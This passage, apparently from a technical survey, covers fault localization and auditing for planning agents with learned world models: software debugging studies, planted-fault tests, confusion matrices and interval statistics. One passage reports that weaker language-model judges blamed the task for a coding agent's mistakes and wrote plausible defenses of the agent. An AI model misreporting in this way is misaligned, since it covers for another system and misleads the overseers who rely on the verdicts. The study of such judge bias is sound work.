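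Most early tests of these methods used artificial faults, which researchers inserted into working programs. Pearson and colleagues checked whether the results also hold for faults that programmers made by accident. They took ten published claims that one method is better than another and tested them on 2,995 artificial and 310 real faults from six Java programs.

On the artificial faults, seven of the claims held up, but only three of those seven differences were large enough to matter. None held up on the real faults, where four of the ten comparisons gave the opposite result and the other six showed no significant difference. The table shows the average rank of the first faulty statement, as a share of all statements.

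| Method | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| Ochiai | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| Tarantula | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| MUSE | 7.8% | 20.6% |

Of the seven methods tested, Metallaxis was the best on artificial faults and the second worst on real ones. One reason is that a single mutation can often undo an artificial fault. If a researcher changes a plus sign to a minus sign, a mutation can change it back and make every failed test pass. Few real faults are that simple, and about 10% involve statements that the mutation tool can't change. Those statements end up last in the ranking, which greatly worsens its average. On a typical real fault, Metallaxis still did slightly better than the other methods.

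Even at 4%, a programmer would have to read 400 statements of a 10,000-statement program to reach the fault. Pearson and colleagues found no significant difference between the Ochiai and Tarantula formulas on real faults, so an auditor probably gains more from choosing better events than from choosing a better formula.

Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, tested whether a ranking helps people find and fix a fault. They gave 24 graduate students faulty versions of the game Tetris and of NanoXML, a library that reads XML files. Each student had 30 minutes per program and used a Tarantula ranking for one of them.

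The ranking made no significant difference overall. Students took 12 minutes 42 seconds on Tetris with the ranking and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it. On NanoXML, they took 20:16 with it and 22:30 without it. Only the ten students who solved both tasks clearly benefited, and only on Tetris, where the ranking reduced their average time from 14:28 to 8:51.

Another ten students used the ranking on both programs. For five of the students, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty Tetris statement from 7th to 35th place and the faulty NanoXML statement from 83rd to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect. The students didn't read the list in order, and some found the Tetris fault through another statement in the same function.

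Seeing the faulty statement often wasn't enough either. Of ten students who clicked on it, only one stopped using the tool then. The others continued for another ten minutes on average. Students asked for the values of variables and an explanation of why each statement was on the list. The study is small and covers only two faults, but it suggests that an auditor should pass on the evidence behind a ranking, such as the predicted and real-outcome costs of the plans, not just the name of the top-ranked component.

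AI agents that repair code may need diagnostic information as well as the location of a fault. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) recommends giving them both, and judging a fault-localization method by how much it contributes to successful repairs.

### Results on neural networks and reinforcement learning

Fault localization for neural networks usually looks for mistakes in a network's design or training settings, such as a learning rate that is too high. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four tools on 22 faulty networks, 13 with artificial faults and 9 with real ones. The 9 real faults were the only ones from a set of 58 that could be reproduced reliably.

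The best tool, DeepFD, identified 31% of the known faults in each network on average. Humbatova and colleagues then searched for other changes that repaired the networks at least as well as the known repair. They found an average of 69 alternatives for each artificial fault and 28 for each real one. When they counted these alternatives as correct too, DeepFD's average rose to 61%.

Part of this increase may be luck, because each tool's score was its best result across all the accepted answers, and a guess is more likely to match one of 70 answers than a single one. DeepFD is also more likely to match by chance because it names up to four of the five possible types of fault. Another tool, UMLAUT, reported the same missing layer for nearly every network, including many that already had it, so this warning is as little help in finding a fault as "the world model ran".

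Mutation-based ranking did better in Ghanbari and colleagues' test on 109 faulty networks from a programming forum. With the MUSE formula, it ranked the faulty layer first in 53 networks, and in 49 when it used only half of the mutations. The best competing tool found 30 of the faults. MUSE did poorly on Java programs, perhaps partly because a program has far more statements to rank than a network has layers.

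*Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) presents a tool that checks the whole process of building a neural network, including the data. It did better than four earlier tools on 83 of 100 faulty programs. For reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) describes a tool that monitors training for warning signs. In a test with 15 experts and developers, it identified 3.6 times as many defects as manual debugging.

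In *Fault Localization for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Morán, Bertolino and colleagues used spectrum-based ranking to find the states in which an agent does badly. They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, with a large penalty wrongly attached to one of 20 groups of states. The ranking usually placed the penalized group near the top, but neighboring groups also looked suspicious because the agent often passes through them just before or after the faulty one. The same could happen in a planning agent's log, where one prediction error can lead to several unusual events in a row.

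Researchers are also trying to make artificial faults more realistic. *µPRL* (2025) derives its mutations from a survey of real faults in reinforcement-learning programs. *BuggyMLE* (2026) reports that an expert considered 27 of 30 inserted machine-learning bugs plausible in real code. AI models were least successful at repairing the bugs that a language model had rated most realistic, so tests on simple artificial faults may overstate how well a method will work on real ones.

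### When the components are learned

These methods assume that a fault has a location, but a fault in a learned world model may not have one. Each of DINO-WM's predictions depends on many parameters. If the model wrongly predicts what happens when the pusher touches a corner of the block, probably no single parameter is wrong. Many changes could correct the prediction, just as Humbatova and colleagues found many repairs for one faulty network. It is more useful to identify the component and the situations in which it fails, such as the world model when the pusher touches a corner, because this shows what training data to collect.

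Model-based diagnosis also assumes that a component is either correct or faulty. A learned world model is slightly wrong almost everywhere, so if "correct" means that every prediction is exact, the method will flag it as faulty in every decision. Limiting the size of the errors wouldn't solve this. The auditor should instead count the world model as faulty in a decision only if its errors ranked a bad plan above a good one, which the auditor can check by rescoring the plans on their real outcomes.

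The methods also treat each test as a clear pass or fail, but a good decision can turn out badly by chance. Suppose replays show that three of the seven bad decisions outside the training range were just unlucky. The auditor should then count them as good, which lowers the Ochiai score for being outside the training range from 0.78 to 0.57. The score for the missing action rises from 0.50 to 0.63, so the missing action now ranks first.

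Some experiments have no natural line between pass and fail. Morán and colleagues counted the half of episodes with the lowest returns as failures, so even an excellent agent would fail half the time. Pouget and colleagues lowered the reward needed for success when too many runs failed. A planning agent's task usually has its own criterion for success, which is a better basis for the labels. If a decision has an uncertain outcome, the auditor can replay it many times and use the share of failures instead of a single label. A decision that fails in 30 of 100 replays would then add 0.3 to the bad count and 0.7 to the good count, and the formulas stay the same.

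## Testing the audit on planted faults

After a real failure, auditors usually can't check whether an audit identified the right component, because they don't know the true cause. They can test the audit by deliberately damaging a component of a working agent and measuring how often the audit identifies it.

### How to plant a fault

Someone other than the auditor should prepare the runs.

1. Choose tasks that the undamaged agent solves with several different search seeds.
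2. Damage one component by a known amount, then rerun the tasks from the same start states with the same seeds.
3. Keep the runs that now fail.
4. Mix them with runs that have two planted faults or none, and give the auditor the logs in random order.
5. Record every verdict before revealing the planted causes.

Step 1 matters because a working agent already has faults. If its search already made it fail a task, damaging the world model doesn't make the world model the cause of that failure.

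| Component | Possible damage | What the audit should find |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Round the predictor's weights to fewer bits | Scoring failure that real outcomes correct |
| Evaluation function | Add noise to the score, or give some features the wrong weight | Scoring failure that remains on real outcomes |
| Search | Cut the number of candidates | Search failure |
| Action abstraction | Delete actions that every solution needs | No permitted plan solves the task |

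Planting a fault in the evaluation function by adding noise can cause two problems. If the agent draws new noise each time it scores an outcome, the auditor can't reproduce the logged costs. If nearly identical outcomes get unrelated noise, a plan that scored well by luck will score worse when the auditor evaluates its real outcome, and the audit will wrongly attribute the fault to the world model. Changing the weights of some features instead avoids both problems.

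The log can also reveal which fault was planted. An auditor who knows that the agent normally tries 300 candidates per round will notice a log with only 30. Varying the budget in some of the undamaged runs makes this clue less useful.

Many planted faults do not make a run fail. *VERSE* (2026) reports that only 35.7% of 3,868 single-step faults planted in 297 successful runs of language-model agents caused failure. The failure rate ranged from 0.4% for shortening the agent's context to 99.2% for duplicating a retry loop. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which tests diagnoses of agents that search documents to answer questions, leaves out runs that recover because they contain no final failure to explain. An auditor should also leave these runs out but report how many there were.

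### Runs with two faults and with none

The auditor's answer key for a run with two planted faults should also include runs with each fault alone. If the agent fails only when both faults are present, the right answer is the pair. If either fault alone causes failure, both need repair. If the agent fails with the damaged search alone but not with the damaged world model alone, the right answer is the search, even though the world model is also damaged. In *VERSE*, 81.0% of runs failed with two faults planted at once, more than with either fault alone.

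*POIROT* (2026) records the planted causes as a list of yes-or-no entries, one for each of seven components, which allows 128 answers, while four components would allow 16. The auditor can count how often the whole list is right and how often each entry is right.

Runs without a planted fault show how often the audit raises a false alarm. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, mixed ten successful runs of a coding agent with 47 failed ones and asked language models to mark the first mistake in each. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. GPT-5.5 reported one in four and OpenAI o3 in three, but these two also found no mistake in about a quarter of the failed runs. Some of the mistakes reported in successful runs may be real, because an agent can make a mistake and recover.

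A low false-alarm rate doesn't show that the audit finds the right cause. A human annotator reported a mistake in only one of the ten successful runs. Shen and colleagues tested ten of the steps this annotator had marked in failed runs by restarting the agent just before and just after each one. For five of those steps, the agent's chance of success was no lower after the step than before it.

The set should also include failures caused by bad luck. An audit that always names a component will get all of these wrong.

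### What a verdict is worth

The table shows invented results for an audit of 250 failures, 50 of each kind.

| Planted fault | "World model" | "Evaluation function" | "Search" | "Action abstraction" | "No fault" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 40 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Evaluation function | 10 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Search | 7 | 3 | 36 | 1 | 3 |
| Action abstraction | 1 | 1 | 6 | 41 | 1 |
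| None (bad luck) | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 32 |

Each row shows how often the audit finds a given fault. The audit identifies the world model as the faulty component in 80% of runs with a planted world-model fault, but also in 20% of runs with a planted evaluation fault. For a real failure, the auditor needs to know how often the world model is at fault when the audit identifies it, which depends on how common each fault is outside the test.

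Suppose real failures come only from these two components, and evaluation faults are three times as common as world model faults. Of 400 failures, 100 come from the world model and 300 from the evaluation function. The audit attributes 80 of the 100 and 60 of the 300 to the world model, so 80 of its 140 world model attributions are correct, or 57%. If both faults were equally common, 80% would be correct.

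If a second test with the same error rates also identifies the world model as the faulty component, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the chance that the world model is at fault rises from 57% to 84%. Two tests that rely on the same known solution probably don't make independent errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

The auditor can estimate how common each fault is from the audit's verdicts on real failures. If m is the share of failures that come from the world model, the audit should say "world model" in this share of cases:

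0.80 × m + 0.20 × (1 − m)

If the audit gives this result in 35% of real failures, m is (0.35 − 0.20)/0.60 = 25%. This assumes the audit finds real faults as often as planted ones.

### How many runs are enough

The rates in such a table are also uncertain. With 50 runs per row, the usual exact 95% intervals are 66% to 90% for the rate of 80%, and 10% to 34% for the rate of 20%. The 57% in the example could be as low as 40% if both rates are at the least favorable ends of their intervals, or as high as 75% if both are at the most favorable ends.

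Auditors also need to compare success rates, for example before and after damaging a component. *Counterfactual Planning Gap* gives a method that works for small samples and applies it to a planner that has to swing a two-part pendulum upright. The planner succeeded in 3 of 10 episodes with perfect predictions and in 0 of 10 with a learned world model. Calculating the 95% interval for the difference takes four steps.

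1. Add one success and one failure to each group, which gives 4/12 = 0.333 and 1/12 = 0.083.
2. Subtract one from the other: 0.333 − 0.083 = 0.250.
3. Compute the standard error: √(0.333 × 0.667/12 + 0.083 × 0.917/12) = 0.158.
4. Compute the interval: 0.250 ± 1.96 × 0.158, or −0.06 to 0.56.

The interval includes zero, so ten episodes per group are too few to show that the world model is at fault. Without the added results, the formula would treat the rate of 0 out of 10 as certain and give an interval of 0.02–0.58, which wrongly suggests a clear difference. With 150 episodes per group, the counts were 40 and 0, and the interval narrowed to 0.19–0.33.

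Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. If damage lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 70%, the auditor needs about 300 tasks per group for an 80% chance that the interval for the difference excludes zero. Using the same tasks for both groups can reduce this number. Planting several faults in the same task adds less information than using new tasks, so the auditor should calculate intervals by resampling whole tasks, as *When Failures Propagate* does with its questions.

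An audit should also be able to return "inconclusive". In *VERSE*, diagnoses with a stated confidence above 0.85 were right 95% of the time, but they covered only 45% of cases.

### Damaging a real planning agent

Jia and colleagues planted a fault of this kind in DINO-WM and JEPA-WM by rounding the weights of each Push-T predictor to between 3 and 6 bits. They left the encoder, the cost function and the search unchanged. They then ran the known-solution test, which compares the agent's score for a working plan with its scores for the candidates it tried. The table shows the results on 32 development tasks (31 for JEPA-WM at full precision).

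| Precision | DINO-WM: failures | DINO-WM: scoring failures | JEPA-WM: failures | JEPA-WM: scoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 bits | 15 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 21 | 19 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 bits | 32 | 29 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 bits | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

With enough damage to the world model, nearly all failures became scoring failures, as they should. JEPA-WM tolerated 6 bits without visible harm, so an auditor needs to try several amounts of damage.

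The 6-bit DINO-WM result also suggests that one fault can hide another. At full precision, seven of the nine failures were search failures. At 6 bits, only three search failures remained, so at least four of the original seven tasks either got a scoring label or no longer failed. The search was probably still weak, but the damaged world model kept the test from detecting some of that weakness.

The test did much worse with a planted search fault. After the researchers cut the search to a tenth of its size, every Metaworld failure still counted as a scoring failure. But the cut raised DINO-WM's failures from 15 to 19 of 28 tasks and JEPA-WM's from 17 to 20, so restoring the original budget would correct at least four of DINO-WM's failures and three of JEPA-WM's. A few of the extra failures could be due to chance, but on this evidence the test can miss a search fault completely when the world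 model is also poor.

These experiments include no planted faults in the evaluation function or the action abstraction, so they cover only part of the table an auditor would want.

### Does the label predict which repair works?

A useful diagnosis should also predict which repairs will help. Jia and colleagues tested this by giving CEM four times as many candidates. If the search is at fault, searching more should find plans with better real outcomes, but if the scoring is at fault, it should mostly find plans that the agent overrates. Before measuring the real-outcome costs, they predicted that the rank correlation between changes in predicted cost and changes in real-outcome cost would be above 0.2 on Push-T, where most failures were search failures, and below 0.2 on Metaworld, where all were scoring failures.

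| | Push-T, DINO-WM | Push-T, JEPA-WM | Metaworld, DINO-WM | Metaworld, JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.51 | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Median real-outcome cost | 0.170 → 0.126 | 0.112 → 0.109 | 0.628 → 0.667 | 0.664 → 0.664 |
| Tasks solved | 62 → 70 of 96 | 68 → 70 of 96 | 45 → 43 of 112 | 27 → 34 of 112 |

All four predictions held, but the evidence is clear only for DINO-WM. For JEPA-WM, the 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.10 to 0.61. JEPA-WM also solved seven more Metaworld tasks with the larger search, compared with a predicted gain of at most three, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

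They then tested whether the label identifies the right repair for a single failure. For search failures, the repair was to start CEM from action sequences taken from similar demonstrations. For scoring failures, it was to average the 30 most similar sequences and execute the result without the world model. They ran both agents on 96 new Push-T episodes at full precision and at 6, 5 and 4 bits, which produced 446 failures. In 188 of these failures, exactly one of the two repairs worked.

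| Label | Only the new starting point worked | Only averaging worked |
|---|---|---|
| Search failure | 71 | 5 |
| Scoring failure | 32 | 80 |

The label indicated the right repair in 151 of the 188 cases, or 80%. To find the level expected by chance, the researchers shuffled the labels among the failures of each agent at each precision. The shuffled labels were right in 135.9 cases on average, well over half, because at some precisions nearly every failure had the same label and the same successful repair. The real labels were right in about 15 more cases (95% interval 6 to 23). Almost all of this gain came from DINO-WM, with 96 correct cases against 83.2 expected by chance. For JEPA-WM, the figures were 55 and 52.7, a difference that could easily be chance.

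Averaging also had an advantage unrelated to the world model. The method chose demonstrations partly by where the pusher ended, so the average tended to leave the pusher near its goal. In 54 of the 80 scoring failures that only averaging repaired, the other repair put the block in place and failed only because the pusher was out of place. When success depended only on the block's position and angle, scoring labels no longer pointed to averaging.

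An engineer can choose repairs just as well by comparing success rates. For each agent and precision, the engineer compares CEM with averaging on development tasks, uses averaging if it succeeds more often, and otherwise improves CEM's starting point. This method repaired 287 of the 446 failures, compared with 277 when each failure's label determined its repair. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that success rates lead to the same choices as their diagnosis, so the diagnosis explains the choices but doesn't improve them. A team that only wants the best available repair may not need the audit. The audit is more useful when the team hasn't built the repairs yet or needs to explain a single failure.

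### Comparing an automatic judge with people

When planting faults is impractical, researchers often compare an automatic judge's verdicts with those of human experts. *Verifying the Verifiers*, a 2026 workshop paper by Hu, Shukla and Huang, reports such a comparison for AutoTriage. AutoTriage uses a language model to decide whether a coding agent failed a benchmark task because it made a mistake or because the task was defective, for example with ambiguous instructions or unreliable tests.

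They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a judge each blame the agent for 80 of 100 failures and the task for 20, and they agree on 90. If they chose at random in these proportions, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, so κ = (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69. A judge that always blamed the agent would agree with the person 80% of the time but have a κ of 0.

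AutoTriage's best version used GPT-5.2 Codex and could run code and tests in an isolated environment. Its agreement with the human annotators was κ = 0.833, compared with 0.929 between the annotators themselves. Being able to run code helped some models more than others. Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* reports human agreement above 0.84 on 158 cases from two benchmarks.

Weaker judges tended to blame the task for the agent's mistakes and write plausible defenses of the agent. A single κ can hide this bias. In the example above, suppose that in all ten disagreements the judge blames the task and the person blames the agent. The judge then reports 30 defective tasks instead of 20, but κ rises to 0.74. A full table of verdicts would show the bias.

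A judge can agree with people and still be wrong, since both can make the same mistakes. When an agent's world model predicts thousands of numbers that people can't read, human labels may be unreliable, and planted faults are a better test.

### Why real faults may be harder to find

A planted fault is usually a single, fairly large change to a working agent, whereas real faults can be small, affect only rare situations and occur together. For example, rounding a predictor's weights affects its predictions everywhere, but a world model trained on too few examples may be wrong only when the agent picks up a key. The procedure above also selects tasks that the agent normally solves, so these tasks are probably easier than the ones it fails without a planted fault. In software, some methods for locating faults did better than others on artificial faults but not on real ones.

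Planted faults can also leave traces that have nothing to do with why the agent failed. *Who&When Pro* tries to limit this by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that judges trained on the benchmark's labels had learned to look for the point where one agent's written reasoning stopped. These judges beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but adding ordinary reasoning after that point lowered their accuracy by up to 99 points.

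Real faults aren't always harder, though. *DataTrace* (2026) compared planted faults in data-processing systems with ten real incidents.

| Model | Correct cause, planted faults | Correct cause, real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |

The two sets had no types of fault in common. Nearly all the real incidents came from incorrect logic that produced no error message, while the planted faults included many structural errors. The results may therefore depend more on the types of fault than on whether someone planted them, but ten incidents are too few to tell.

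An auditor can make planted faults more realistic by damaging the training instead of the finished component. For example, a world model trained without recordings of the pusher touching a corner of the block should fail naturally when that contact matters. Old versions of the agent can also serve as test cases. If a later version fixed a failure by changing only the evaluation function, the auditor can check whether an audit of the old version identifies the evaluation function as the cause.
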